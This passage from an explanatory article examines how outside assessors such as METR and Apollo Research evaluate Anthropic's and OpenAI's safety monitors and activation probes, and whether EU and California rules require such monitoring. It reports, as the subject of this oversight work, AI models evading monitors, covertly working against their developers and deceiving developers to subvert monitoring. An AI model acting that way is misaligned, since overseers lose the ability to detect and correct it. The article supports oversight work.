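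Anthropic expanded METR's access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Not knowing the architecture could make it harder to examine a probe, because a probe's performance depends on which part of the model it reads.

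Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a lab that evaluates AI models) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task, which includes monitoring systems, source code and model checkpoints (saved versions of a model). An assessor with a checkpoint and suitable tools can compute the model's activations without relying on OpenAI's description of them.

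| Assessor | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what monitors missed | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers without detection | Employees' statements need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent support |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests after training | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
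| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Only Goodfire's assignment focuses on a model's internals, and it looks more like help with development than an audit. Goodfire will use its tools to monitor training runs, fix undesired behaviour and improve alignment. METR's work may be more useful for judging the monitors, because it includes searching for failures they missed. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a broader test of the monitoring system, but they have not agreed on the test's scope.

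OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics argue that these agreements fall short. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

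Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on technical, security or intellectual property grounds. But under the terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. That is better than the arrangement for the summer test of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report from that test, but METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose the redactions.

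Access to a probe's raw scores and to unflagged cases matters more for evaluating the probe than the number of assessors. An assessor who sees only the cases the company's monitor flagged can check for false alarms but can't estimate what share of risky cases the monitor catches.

### What laws and voluntary commitments require

Companies can use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the provisions METR quotes, companies must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The code lists monitoring and filtering of inputs and outputs among its example safeguards, but it does not require probes. An appendix mentions that evaluation teams may need access to a model's activations, but it does not require companies to monitor them continuously.

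California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including a model evading oversight. Developers must also report certain serious incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to subvert monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law doesn't mention activations, but if a company's framework specifically promised to monitor them, the law would require the company to keep that promise. This gives cautious companies a reason to keep their wording general.

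OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. Its separate Preparedness Framework can go beyond the law, so a practice described there is not necessarily a legal duty.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the six signatories of the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". These assessments could cover activation probes, but OpenAI's description doesn't require a company to have any.

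On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, the criteria for passing the first limit would focus on how well developers can monitor their models. The proposal does not settle how the limits would be enforced. It would also need to define monitoring, because OpenAI's current definition of monitorability covers a model's "reasoning and actions" but not its activations.
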